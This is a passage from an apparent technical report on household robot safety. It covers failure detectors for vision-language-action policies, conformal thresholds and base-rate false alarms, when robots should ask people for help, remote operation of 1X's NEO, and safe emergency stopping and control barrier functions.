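*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) combines two of the checks that take little compute. Its detector raises an alarm if either the Mahalanobis distance or the mismatch between successive plans is too high, and it needs no recorded failures. The mismatch catches jerky, erratic movement, but it can miss a robot that keeps retrying the same failed action, because the robot's plans may then be consistent. The distance does better in that case.

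They tested the detector on six real tasks with two policies, π0.5 and the smaller X-VLA, using about 80 runs per test. Their main score was the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct and recall is the share of failures caught, so a perfect detector again scores 1. On a long kitchen task with X-VLA, the combination scored 1.00, while a method that compares overlapping plans using 32 samples scored 0.30. On a task with π0.5 that depended on following spoken-style instructions, the combination scored 0.79 and the entropy method 0.93. The combination ranked in the top three on nearly every task and added one to three milliseconds to each decision, while the rival methods were too slow to run live.

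The detector can miss a failure if both the features and the plans stay steady, for example when the robot confidently stops or ignores an instruction. Seligmann and colleagues warn against relying on the detector alone around people.

### A second model that checks the work

A separate model that looks at the result might detect when a robot has confidently done the wrong thing. In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model to do this. It reads a description of each step, compares images from before and after, and judges whether the step succeeded. It also checks the plan before the robot starts. They built a dataset of over 36,000 examples, creating the failures by altering successes, for instance by making a simulated gripper miss its object or pairing a real recording with the wrong instruction.

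Guardian judged 86%, 77% and 85% of steps correctly on three real-world test sets not used in its training. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a general model now several generations old, scored 80%, 77% and 79%. Pacaud and colleagues then connected Guardian to a real robot arm that could retry up to three times. In half the runs, a person moved or swapped objects during the task. The table gives successes out of 20.

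| Task | Undisturbed: no checker | Undisturbed: untrained checker | Undisturbed: Guardian | Disturbed: no checker | Disturbed: untrained checker | Disturbed: Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put food in a box | 15 | 12 | 18 | 4 | 10 | 15 |
| Arrange fruit on plates | 10 | 9 | 14 | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Stack cups | 9 | 7 | 12 | 2 | 6 | 11 |

Guardian helped most when someone interfered. When nobody interfered, using the same base model as a checker without training it on the failure examples made the robot worse at all three tasks. A maker who adds an off-the-shelf model as a safety check should therefore also measure its effect during normal operation.

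Across four test sets, Guardian recognised 91% of successful steps and caught 76% of failed ones. It caught 96% of failures in which nothing had moved, but only 61% of those in which the right object ended up in the wrong place or state. It also caught 63% of plans that named the wrong object. In a sample of 300 judgments, most of its mistakes came from misdescribing the images rather than from faulty reasoning about them. A checker could easily make the same kind of mistake with the hearing aid by describing it as a toy part.

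Guardian is also slow. It takes 4.3 seconds per check if it writes out its reasoning and 0.7 seconds, with slightly lower accuracy, if it doesn't. Because it compares images from before and after a step, it can detect that the robot has spilled the tea but can't prevent the spill.

### Choosing a threshold

A score can trigger an alarm only after someone sets a threshold. Conformal prediction sets the threshold from examples and works with any score. Roboticists also use it to decide when a robot should ask a question.

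Suppose engineers record 99 successful episodes and keep the highest score from each. They want false alarms in no more than 10% of successful episodes, so $\alpha = 0.1$. With $n$ recorded successes, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest score, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil = \lceil 100 \times 0.9 \rceil = 90.$$

This works because the score of the next successful episode, the 100th, is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking if the episode is the same kind as the others. It causes a false alarm only if it exceeds the 90th smallest of the original 99 scores, which puts it in the top ten of the 100. The chance of that is 10 in 100, and ties can only lower it.

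The 10% false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 99 episodes the engineers might have recorded. The threshold from one particular set could easily have a true rate of 7% or 13%. The guarantee also doesn't limit how many failures the detector misses. A detector that produced random numbers would satisfy it and catch about one failure in ten.

Small samples also make the threshold sensitive to outliers. Seligmann and colleagues used 20 successes and a 5% target, which gives $k = \lceil 21 \times 0.95 \rceil = 20$, so their threshold was the highest score in the set. One odd episode can push that score so high that the alarm almost never goes off, and they attribute low recall in some of their tests to such outliers. On the instruction-following task with π0.5, their combined detector raised no false alarms but caught only 33% of failures. On the kitchen task with the same model,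 the Mahalanobis distance alone caught 1%.

### Why a new home can break the guarantee

The ranking argument assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 100 episodes is equally probable, so we must have no advance reason to expect the new episode to differ from the others. In a customer's home, the floor, light, toys and cat all differ from those in the maker's test homes, so every new episode differs from the test episodes in the same ways. If strong sunlight raises all the scores until only 60% of successful episodes score below the old threshold, the false-alarm rate is 40%, regardless of the rate the engineers calculated.

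The guarantee can stop holding even if the robot stays in the same home. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists hardware wear and sensor drift among the causes, so a threshold that suited a new robot may not suit the same robot two years later.

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested such thresholds in 14 simulated experiments, each with some tasks held back from the probes' training. A standard conformal threshold met its false-alarm target in at most 21% of experiments on the unseen tasks, and in 57% to 71% on familiar ones. The misses on familiar tasks don't necessarily mean the method failed, because its guarantee covers only the average false-alarm rate, and many individual experiments can miss the target even when the average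 meets it.

Their own method looks for a threshold that limits false alarms and also catches a minimum share of failures before they happen. If it can't find one, it returns none. This happened in 4 to 7 of the 14 experiments, depending on the target. Where it did return a threshold, the false-alarm limit held on unseen tasks in 40% to 86% of cases. That is much better than 21%, but it leaves out some of the harder experiments, where the method returned no threshold. A maker would still benefit from finding out before the robot goes on sale that its detector can't meet the target.

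The scores themselves also got worse on new tasks. Podolinsky and colleagues averaged the share of failures caught in time over all false-alarm rates up to 40%. On a real robot, their probe scored 47.6 out of 100 on familiar tasks and 25.8 on unseen ones. An alarm that went off at random at the start of an episode would score 20.

One partial remedy is to train and calibrate a probe on deliberately disturbed runs. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) added clutter, distracting objects and reworded instructions to these runs, then tested the probe on a real arm with new objects, new tasks and different lighting. The paper reports F1, which combines precision and recall, averaged over a range of thresholds. F1 rose from 0.75 to 0.81 with one policy and from 0.41 to 0.54 with another. However, an alarm that went off in every run would have scored 0.73 with the second policy,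 because that policy failed more than half the time.

The disturbances help only as far as they resemble what the robot later encounters. A maker could also recalibrate in the customer's home, using successes recorded while somebody supervises the robot's first weeks. At a 10% target, the formula needs at least nine successes, and preferably many more. The threshold would then suit that home until conditions there changed, for example with a new carpet or a puppy.

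### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose that the calibration holds, and that the detector catches 90% of hazardous episodes and raises false alarms in 10% of the others. Most episodes in a home are harmless, so assume 20 in every 1,000 are hazardous.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hazardous episodes | 18 | 2 |
| 980 harmless episodes | 98 | 882 |

Only 18 of the 116 alarms are real, or fewer than one in six. Podolinsky and colleagues give the general formula, which is Bayes' rule:

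$$P(\text{hazard} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}.$$

Here $p$ is the share of episodes that are hazardous, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. In Lee and Har's test with the black cup, 40% of the runs failed. At that failure rate ($p = 0.4$), the same detector's alarms would be right 86% of the time. Laboratory tests need many failures to measure how well a detector works, so their precision figures will usually be far higher than a family would see at home.

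A robot that carries out 20 episodes a day would reach 1,000 in 50 days. Its owner would get about two false alarms a day and might well stop taking them seriously before the robot first missed a hazard. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 1.8% with no loss of detection. Raising the alarm threshold would reduce false alarms, but it would also reduce the share of hazards detected.

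A second check can remove many of the false alarms. If a checker with Guardian's error rates examined all 116 alarms, about 14 real and 9 false ones would remain, but the robot would miss six hazards instead of two. These estimates assume that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, but both might mistake the hearing aid for a toy.

How many false alarms a family will tolerate depends on how the robot responds to them. Few people would mind if it slowed down for a second 98 times in 50 days, but 98 phone calls would be annoying. One detector can have a low threshold for slowing down and a higher one for interrupting somebody. It will still miss some hazards. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), which presents another failure detector, recommends using that detector as one part of a system that may include hardware limits and supervision.

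### Failing at the task and doing harm

The last calculation was about hazardous episodes, but most of these studies measured whether a detector could predict failure at the task. *MANIGUARD* (2026), a set of simulated safety tests, scores the two separately, which gives four possible outcomes. In the living room they might be:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | The toys are in the basket and the hearing aid is on the table | The floor is clear and the hearing aid is at the bottom of the basket |
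| Task not completed | The robot stops with two toys left on the floor | The robot spills tea on the cat and stops |

A perfect detector of task failure would raise an alarm for both outcomes in the bottom row but not for the hearing aid. If engineers trained it on recordings labelled by task success, its training data would include runs like the hearing aid one as examples of success.

*EAST* (2026) describes a simulated run in which a robot broke a safety rule and then completed its task. The completion check and all 25 readings taken afterwards indicated success. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) audited seven robot models on 90 simulated kitchen and tabletop tasks and also found violations in successful runs. A model with a higher success rate wasn't necessarily safer.

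Huang and colleagues check for harm directly, with rules about what must happen over time. For example, once the robot has grasped an object, it must hold the object steadily until it lets go, and after touching raw food, it mustn't touch anything clean until it has been sanitised. A program checks each step of the run and records every violation, even if the robot later recovers. Harm can also occur after the robot reaches its goal, so *SafeStage* (2026) keeps the simulation running for five more seconds, long enough to catch a badly placed mug falling off a shelf.

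These programs read the simulator's exact record of every object and contact, but a robot in a home has to estimate that information from its sensors.

Makers could instead train detectors on runs labelled for harm. Real accidents are rare and makers would not want to stage them with a toddler, but harm to property is easier to stage. A maker can leave broken hearing aids among the toys in its test homes and label every run in which the robot puts one in the basket as a failure. It would have to do the same for keys, pills and other objects, so the detector would still depend on which ones its staff thought to include.

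## Asking the owner or a remote operator

When a robot can't identify a small plastic object on the floor, it can ask someone. If the object is a hearing aid, the owner will recognise it at once, even if hearing aids never appeared in the robot's training data. But every question interrupts somebody, and answering one about each sock would be more trouble than tidying the room by hand.

### When a question is worth the interruption

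Let $p$ be the probability that the robot's next action is a mistake, $H$ the harm that mistake would do, and $c$ the cost of interrupting somebody. The robot should ask if

$$pH > c.$$

Suppose the robot is 97% sure that an object belongs in the toy basket, but there is a 3% chance that it is a hearing aid. If losing a hearing aid counts as 100 units of harm and an interruption as 2, the expected harm of putting the object in the basket is 0.03 × 100 = 3, so the robot should ask. Putting a toy brick in the wrong basket might do only 1 unit of harm. That is less than the harm of an interruption, so the robot shouldn't ask about the brick, even if it has no idea where the brick goes.

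This assumes that the answer is correct and arrives in time. If a question prevents the mistake only with probability $a$, the condition becomes $apH > c$. For the hearing aid, $a$ has to be above two thirds, so the question isn't worth asking if the owner taps "yes" without looking half the time.

The formula also leaves out a third choice, leaving the object alone for now. If leaving the hearing aid on the floor carries an expected loss of 1 unit, because someone might step on it, that is better than either asking or going ahead. The robot could then finish the room and ask about all the leftover objects together, with photographs, much as some vacuum owners already review pictures of obstacles. One question about ten objects is little more trouble for the owner than a question about one.

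The hardest number to get right is $p$. If the robot mistakes the hearing aid for a toy part and puts $p$ at 0.001, the expected harm is 0.1, so the robot doesn't ask.

### Choosing among candidate actions

In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) used conformal prediction to decide when a robot that plans with a language model should ask for help. As far as they knew, they were the first to do this. Much of the later work builds on their system, KnowNo.

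Suppose someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. The language model writes four possible next steps, and KnowNo adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". Each option is labelled with a letter. The model is then asked which option is right, and KnowNo records the probability it gives to each letter. Language models tend to give long sentences a lower probability than short ones simply because they have more words, and using letters avoids this bias.

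Engineers calibrate KnowNo on scenarios where they know the right answer. Each scenario's score is 1 minus the probability the model gave to that answer, and they choose a threshold $\hat q$ by the same kind of ranking that sets an alarm threshold. In a new situation $x$, KnowNo keeps every option $y$ whose probability $\hat f(x)_y$ is high enough:

$$C(x) = \{\,y : \hat f(x)_y \ge 1-\hat q\,\}.$$

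The robot carries out the remaining option if there is only one, and asks a person to choose if there are more. Suppose the cut-off is 0.2, and the model gives 0.55 to putting the hearing aid in the toy basket, 0.25 to putting it on the table, 0.12 to leaving it, 0.05 to putting it in the bin and 0.03 to the unlisted option. Only the first two are above the cut-off, so the robot would ask whether the object goes in the basket or on the table.

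A chore with several steps needs more care because each step changes what the robot faces next. KnowNo scores a whole sequence by its least certain correct step, so the guarantee covers the full plan. Ren and colleagues also tightened the threshold so that the target held with 99% probability for the particular examples they collected, rather than only on average.

KnowNo was tested on two real robots. An arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, though it had information about only some of them. A mobile robot in an office kitchen was given vague or potentially unsafe requests like the one about the bowl.

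| | Sorting toy food | Office kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Target success rate | 75% | 85% |
| Correct plans | 76% | 87% |
| Completed tasks | 74% | 76% |
| How often it asked | 58% of steps, 92% of trials | 67% of tasks |
| Completed tasks without help | 38% | 51% |

Asking nearly doubled the success rate for the toy food. A simpler method, which adds options until their total probability passes a limit, needed questions in 72% of steps and 81% of kitchen tasks to produce equally good plans. Both rates would be too high for a home, but the test requests were deliberately ambiguous, and most household requests should need fewer questions.

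In the kitchen, the robot's plans met the target success rate, but its task completion rate fell short. The guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out the actions it chooses, so it doesn't cover execution errors such as dropping an object.

A guaranteed success rate is also weak evidence that the planner is good. When Ren and colleagues tried GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, it favoured the later multiple-choice letters whatever they stood for. KnowNo still met its target for correct plans by asking for help in 86% of cases. A maker who advertises a success rate that includes human help should therefore publish how often the robot needed it.

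Calibration also takes time. The researchers used 400 examples, which took about four hours to label for tasks with several steps. They imagine a robot collecting such examples with its owner at home, but few owners would want to answer 400 practice questions first.

### When the right action is missing

The language model may not propose the right action. If "an option not listed here" passes the cut-off, the robot asks and the owner can supply the missing action. If several options pass and all are wrong, the owner has to notice that none of them fits and halt the robot, but an owner in a hurry might pick the least bad one instead. If only one option passes and it is wrong, the robot carries it out without asking.

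KnowNo's guarantee allows for some of these errors, since a target of 85% permits 15% of tasks to fail. But it covers only scenarios of the same kind as the calibration examples, and it assumes that the text given to the language model describes the relevant objects. Ren and colleagues name this assumption as a main limitation. If the object detector mislabels a hearing aid, the robot can therefore put it in the toy basket without asking.

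In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) criticise KnowNo's assumption that the robot can always carry out the chosen plan. Their system starts from movements the robot can produce, sampling ten from its policy. A learned world model predicts the outcome of each, and a vision-language model describes these outcomes. The vision-language model then chooses among the descriptions and "none of the above".

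If one movement remains after calibration, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks what the user meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take over and correct its movement. This distinguishes cases where the robot doesn't know what its owner wants from cases where it knows but can't do it. A few words from the owner will help in the first case, but the second requires someone with a controller.

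They also reduce overconfidence by making the model consider what the user might have meant. Someone asks the robot to put a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten sampled movements use the right-hand hole. A vision-language model asked directly tends to pick the right-hand hole. Yuan and colleagues have it list the possible intentions $\theta$ first and then combine them:

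$$P(y) = \sum_\theta P(y \mid \theta)\,P(\theta).$$

If the model assigns a 10% chance to the user being left-handed, "none of the above" gets a probability of about 0.1 instead of almost zero. In the living room, the same step could raise the possibility that the owner wants small electronics kept out of the toy basket, as long as the description mentions electronics.

*INSIGHT* (2025) looks for signs that a robot needs help in the probabilities a vision-language-action model assigns to each piece of its output. Models that tracked these signals over time were useful for triggering help requests, and were most reliable when trained on detailed labels. Conformal prediction was useful mainly as a diagnostic baseline.

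A robot gains much more from asking for help at the right moments than at random ones. In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) trained a predictor to estimate how far the robot's next action would be from an expert's. The robot hands over to the expert when the estimate is too high. With one robot model, the average success rate in simulation was 62.8% without help, 65.5% when the robot asked at random moments, and 72.0% when it asked equally often but based on the predictor's estimates.

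They run complete tasks with each possible threshold and count how many fail. They accept a threshold only if so few failures would be unlikely at the maximum permitted failure rate. For example, an engineer who tests ten thresholds on 100 tasks each, and wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 20%, could accept only thresholds with nine failures or fewer. This takes 1,000 runs, which is manageable in a simulator but impractical in a family's home.

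The method reached its target in 11 of 12 simulated settings, but the targets ranged from 35% to 80% and measured task completion, not harm avoidance. On long tasks, one model passed two thirds of its decisions to the expert and still completed only 43%. The "expert" was another trained policy, which responds immediately and has no lapses in attention, unlike a human operator.

When Liu and colleagues added the expert's corrections to the robot's memory, it succeeded more often and made fewer requests for help. But each addition changes the robot's behaviour, so the guarantee requires a new threshold and a new set of runs. A maker whose robot learns from every remote session would have to recalibrate it regularly.

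### NEO's scheduled experts

Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) explained in *NEO Home Robot* that owners of 1X's robot, NEO, can book remote operators, or "experts", and that NEO also learns from them. The operators wear virtual-reality headsets, and the owner can give them a list of harder tasks, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot 'NEO' Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, told the press that NEO can't pick up hot, sharp or very heavy things, which would rule out the mug of tea.

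Owners of the NEO robot can limit remote operators' access to their homes. Operators need the owner's explicit approval each time they connect, according to Robots in Life's *1X NEO by 1X Technologies*. Ynetnews' *NEO* describes time windows in which operators may take control, blurred faces, and no-go zones such as bedrooms and bathrooms.

Reports differ on what NEO's no-go zones do. The Robot Report describes them as places where the robot will never go, while Ynetnews describes them as places it is not allowed to enter under remote control. Someone who wants to keep NEO away from an aquarium would need to know which is right, because a rule that applies only to operators would still let the robot go there on its own.

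When Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried NEO in October 2025, it performed none of its tasks autonomously (Merritt, 2025, *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*). It took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and five minutes to put three glasses and some dishes in the dishwasher (DroneXL, 2025). Having a human in control doesn't remove the physical hazards of a 30 kg robot. NEO nearly toppled over while closing the dishwasher, according to Stern's own account, quoted in Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo* (2025).

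Børnich said that operators would do much of the work at first. In *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X’s NEO humanoid*, Crowe (2025) argued that the company should go further and sell NEO as a robot for remote workers to operate. Crowe had yet to see a humanoid finish a whole chore, such as laundry from emptying the pockets to putting the clothes away, and thought a remote cleaner was far more practical for now.

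In January 2026, 1X announced a model, trained on internet video and robot data, that lets NEO attempt tasks with objects it has never encountered (1X, 2026). But in July, Vargas (2026) wrote in *Home robots can already walk* that NEO still needed reliable autonomy before it could handle everyday chores. The same month, 钟 (2026) cited a Wired report in *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* that engineers had pre-programmed or remotely controlled some of the movements in a video of NEO's new hands.

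In late October, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) still described NEO as working under an operator in a headset. On 3 November, Koetsier's *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (2026) called it "upcoming", with home deliveries promised before the end of the year. 1X had not specified which functions would be fully autonomous, according to a report carried by OODAloop, so buyers couldn't tell how much of the housework a remote operator would do.

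### How often a person has to step in

A buyer could learn that from an intervention rate if the maker explained how it counted interventions. The rates for the systems above measure quite different things.

| System | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues, toy food | Planning steps with a question | 58% |
| Liu and colleagues, averages for three models | Decisions passed to the expert | 21% to 49% |
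| Yuan and colleagues, moving a cup | Movement steps under human control, plus one per question | 6% |
| NEO, October 2025 press test | Tasks under remote control | 100% |

The 6% compares with 10% when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 16% when the robot asked because several copies of its policy disagreed. Yuan and colleagues counted each question as a single movement step, which favors their method because a step lasts a fraction of a second and an owner called away from dinner would lose more time than that. However, the 10% leaves out the effort of watching the robot the whole time.

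If a robot needs a person for 6% of its working time, one operator could in principle support 16 robots. At 49%, the operator could support two. These are upper limits, because requests don't arrive neatly one after another. If one operator handles requests that come at random, and most are short but a few are long, the average wait is roughly

$$W = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,s,$$

where $\rho$ is the share of time the operator is busy and $s$ is the average length of a request. With four-minute requests, an operator who is busy 60% of the time keeps each robot waiting six minutes on average. At 80%, the wait is 16 minutes. A company that tries to save money by giving each operator more robots therefore makes help much slower, and probably gets more tired operators as well.

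Scheduled sessions with a remote operator avoid the queue and suit chores the robot doesn't know how to do. If NEO can't load a particular dishwasher, the dirty plates can wait until an operator is free on Thursday. Scheduling doesn't help when a toddler steps into the robot's path, because the robot has to respond immediately.

### What operators and owners miss

Even an operator who is already connected sees the room through the robot's cameras, so they can't see a cat behind the robot, and a laundry basket in its arms can hide a toddler in front of it. Touch may not help either. NEO's new hands measure pressure and slip, according to 钟, but an operator can feel a cat through a blanket only if the system transmits those signals.

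Blurring people in the operator's view protects their privacy but somewhat reduces safety. The Jerusalem Post describes blurring whole figures, not just faces, so that the operator can't see them. But an operator needs to see a toddler's hands to know whether the child is reaching for the robot. A system could replace the child with a plain moving outline that hides the child's identity but still shows the hands.

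The owner's approval doesn't cover the privacy of other people in the room. The Jerusalem Post reports that 1X will ask people who pre-order NEO to let operators look into their homes and the company collect training data. The visiting toddler's parents haven't agreed to either. Crowe wants 1X to be upfront about when someone is controlling a robot remotely, and a light on the robot's head would at least let visitors know.

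Owners and operators also know different things. An operator knows how to make the robot grip an awkward handle, while the owner knows that the cat likes to sleep under the blanket. A robot that sends every question to whoever is available will often get a confident answer from someone who lacks the relevant knowledge.

Some owners approve without looking. If the robot asks "Does this go in the toy basket?" whenever it is 97% sure, and its estimates are accurate, an owner who always says yes will be right 97 times in 100. The habit saves time and almost never causes trouble, but the owner won't catch the mistake when the object is a hearing aid. Ren and colleagues' guarantee depends on people answering faithfully, as do most calculations of this kind.

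It would be better for the robot to show a close-up photograph and ask what the object is, because the owner can't answer that with an automatic yes. The maker could also have the robot occasionally ask about an object it already knows, such as the television remote, to measure whether the owner is paying attention, though each check would make the owner a little less patient. The robot's other safety checks should keep running whatever the owner answers, and also when an operator takes control.

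### Delay and lost connections

In the earlier example of the protective stop space, a robot that reacted by itself needed about 1.5 metres to stop for a running toddler. If an operator has to trigger the stop, and the video, the operator's reaction and the returning command take a total of one second, the distance grows to 2.9 metres, assuming the operator is already connected and looking the right way. If the robot first spends 30 seconds finding an operator, the toddler could run 45 metres in that time.

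Robots in Life points out that remote control also needs a working internet connection and a live camera stream. A frozen picture can be more dangerous than a blank one, because the operator may keep steering by it after a toddler has left the sofa. The robot can guard against this by timestamping each image and rejecting any command based on one that is too old. Even within a fairly strict limit of half a second, a toddler running at 1.5 metres a second covers 75 centimetres.

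If the connection drops while the robot is carrying a mug, nobody outside the home can help, and the robot has to put the mug down safely by itself.

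## Stopping and recovering without causing new harm

When a robot loses contact with its operator or its failure detector raises an alarm, it has to reach a safe state, one in which it presents no impending hazard. A robot vacuum can usually do this by stopping on a flat floor, but a robot holding a mug of hot tea within a toddler's reach is still a hazard after it stops moving.

A safe state can also become unsafe without the robot doing anything. If the robot halts beside an empty sofa and the toddler then climbs up and leans on the robot's arm, the robot has to respond again.

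### Protective stops and emergency stops

The robot's own safeguards trigger a protective stop, for instance when a child comes too close. A person triggers an emergency stop, usually by pressing a red button, when something is going wrong or is about to. IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories according to what happens to the motors' power.

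| Category | What happens | Example in a living room |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The motors lose power at once | A vacuum rolls to a halt, but a humanoid collapses |
| 1 | The motors bring the robot to a controlled stop, then lose power | A humanoid lowers itself to the floor and switches off |
| 2 | The motors bring the robot to a controlled stop and keep their power | A humanoid stands still, holding its balance and its load |

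An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, so it always ends with the motors off. A protective stop can be category 0, 1 or 2.

Anyone who presses an emergency button on a humanoid's body is within arm's length, where the robot may land if it falls. A toddler might also press the button because it is red. A second button on the wall would let an adult stop the robot from a distance. Whoever pressed the button, a category 1 stop would give the robot time to lower itself before losing power.

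### When cutting the power is safe

Cutting the power is safe if nothing will fall, nothing will stay squeezed and the robot can't topple. A robot vacuum usually meets all three conditions, and switching it off stops the brush from winding in more of a child's hair. Cutting the power is also the best response to some software failures, because it doesn't depend on the software that has failed.

When a robot arm loses power, what happens to the object it is holding depends on the design of the hand. A hand that needs power to grip will open and drop a mug. A hand with a brake or a spring will keep hold of the mug, but also of a toddler's fingers. A manual release that works without tools would help free the fingers, but only if an adult is home to use it.

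An arm without brakes sinks when it loses power. If the arm and its load weigh 5 kg and drop half a metre, they release about 25 joules, more than the kinetic energy of a 30 kg humanoid walking at 1 metre a second. If the arm has brakes, it may lock in place while it is pressing a child against a cupboard.

*A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) reports the findings of a study group at IEEE, the engineers' professional association. It quotes ISO guidance on robot hands and tools, which asks makers to ensure that losing power doesn't lead to "loss of load, unexpected motion, or other hazards". A robot arm bolted to a bench can usually meet this condition, but the group points out that a humanoid can't, because losing power at any time could make it fall over.

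### Stopping distance with and without tea

As in the calculation for unseen space, a robot's stopping distance is $v\,t_r + v^2/2a$, where $v$ is its speed, $t_r$ is the delay before it brakes and $a$ is its braking rate. At 0.8 metres a second with a delay of 0.25 seconds, it travels 0.2 metres before braking begins. Braking at 1 metre per second squared takes another 0.32 metres, for a total of 0.52 metres. If the robot brakes half as hard, the braking distance doubles to 0.64 metres and the total rises to 0.84 metres.

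A robot carrying tea may need the gentler stop. During steady braking on a level path, the tea's surface settles at an angle whose tangent is $a/g$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. The angle is 5.8 degrees at the harder braking rate and 2.9 degrees at the gentler one. If the braking starts suddenly, the tea first swings to about twice that angle, so in a mug 8 centimetres across it would rise about 8 millimetres up the side in the hard stop and 4 in the gentle one.

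The robot carrying the tea therefore has to start braking 32 centimetres earlier. It could instead travel at 0.6 metres a second, which brings its stopping distance back to 0.51 metres. Leaving two centimetres free at the top of the mug would also help.

Suppose a toddler steps out 0.6 metres ahead of the robot. If its hands are empty, the robot stops 8 centimetres short, but with the gentler braking it is still moving at about half a metre a second when it reaches the child. In a similar example with a container of water, Tsai and colleagues would have the robot avoid the person first and then limit the spill. That order makes sense for cold water, but a spilled mug of scalding tea may harm a toddler more than a slow bump. The designers have to settle the priority in advance because the robot won't have time to ask.

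### Braking with a model of the liquid

A robot can do better than braking more softly. In *Emergency Stopping for Liquid-manipulating Robots*, Hynninen and Kyrki (2026) had a robot arm carry water in a cylinder 8 centimetres across along a looping path. They triggered an emergency stop near the fastest point, at about half a metre a second.

A controller that avoided abrupt changes in acceleration, but had no model of the liquid, stopped an arm carrying water in 0.73 seconds. The water's surface tilted by 22.3 degrees, and some spilled. With a model of the liquid, the arm took 0.87 seconds to stop and the tilt reached 5.3 degrees, just over the researchers' limit of 5. Braking steadily over 0.73 seconds would have tilted the water by less than 8 degrees, so how a robot spreads its braking over time can matter more than how long it takes to stop.

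Their model treats the water as a pendulum hanging inside the container, with the surface always at right angles to the rod. The controller looks two seconds ahead for the quickest stop that keeps

$$|\theta_p - \theta_c| \le 5^\circ$$

in each of two directions, where $\theta_p$ is the pendulum's angle and $\theta_c$ is the container's. The arm can therefore tilt the container along with the water, much as a waiter tilts a tray. The controller recalculates this stop 20 times a second throughout the task, so it has a plan ready when the alarm comes.

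Hynninen and Kyrki also tested the controller with an incorrect model of the liquid. When the model's pendulum was 50% too long, the water tilted by 8.1 degrees. When it was 50% too short, the arm stopped more gently than necessary, with a tilt of 1.8 degrees. In simulation, however, errors in both directions broke the limit by similar amounts, so a short pendulum is not always the cautious guess.

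The method assumes that the water is level with the container when the stop begins, which may be false if a toddler has just knocked the arm. It also treats every direction as equally hazardous, so it might choose a stop that swings the tea towards the child. The researchers mention that the pendulum model fits cylinders and boxes, while real mugs often have more complicated shapes. They tested one path on one fixed arm, so a robot that also walks would need separate tests.

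### Keeping a way out

A robot moving at 0.8 metres a second towards a toddler 40 centimetres away hasn't touched the child, but it can no longer stop in time. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes this as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control, where actions that break no limit now can make a later failure unavoidable. Engineers have three main ways to intervene before that happens.

**Control barrier functions.** The filter that kept a cup of water away from books used a control barrier function $h$ as its safety margin. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, define one by the condition

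$$\sup_{u \in U}\big[L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)\,u\big] \ge -\alpha(h(x)).$$

The expression in brackets is the rate at which the margin changes when the robot is in state $x$ and takes action $u$. The first term comes from the robot's existing motion and the second from the action. The function $\alpha$ is zero when the margin is zero and increases with it. The condition requires that, in every state, at least one available action keeps the margin from shrinking faster than $\alpha$ allows. Ames and colleagues prove that if the robot always takes such an action, it never leaves the permitted region. If noise pushes it out, the same rule brings it back.

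Suppose engineers want a robot to stay half a metre from a toddler who is standing still. The obvious margin, the distance minus half a metre, isn't enough, because the robot could arrive at the edge too fast to stop. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, identify this as the main difficulty: a limit on position doesn't guarantee that the robot has an action that can keep to it. A better margin subtracts the braking distance as well:

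$$h = d - 0.5 - \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

At 0.8 metres a second with an assumed braking rate of $a = 1$, the robot has to start braking by the time it is 0.82 metres from the child. If a heavy laundry basket halves its real braking rate, it will need 0.64 metres to stop instead of 0.32, and will end up 18 centimetres from the child. The guarantee fails because it assumed the full braking rate. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) extends the theory to errors in the equations of motion, but a maker still needs to estimate how large those errors could be. If the robot's map has no ferret in it, the robot won't keep any margin around the ferret.

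**Reachability.** This method works backwards from the failures to find every state from which the robot can still avoid them, even if everyone around it moves in the worst way the model permits. This set of states provides a very strong safety guarantee, but Kim and colleagues explain that finding it for a complicated robot in real time takes far too much computation. They calculated the set for a simulated object with four state variables, two for position and two for speed. If each variable could take 20 values, there would be 160,000 combinations. The model of the arm carrying water has 13 variables, which would give about 82 quadrillion combinations.

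The guarantee also depends on limits that engineers set for how fast others can move and how hard the robot can brake. A cat leaping from a bookshelf may move faster than they assumed, and a robot carrying a full laundry basket may not be able to brake as hard as they assumed.

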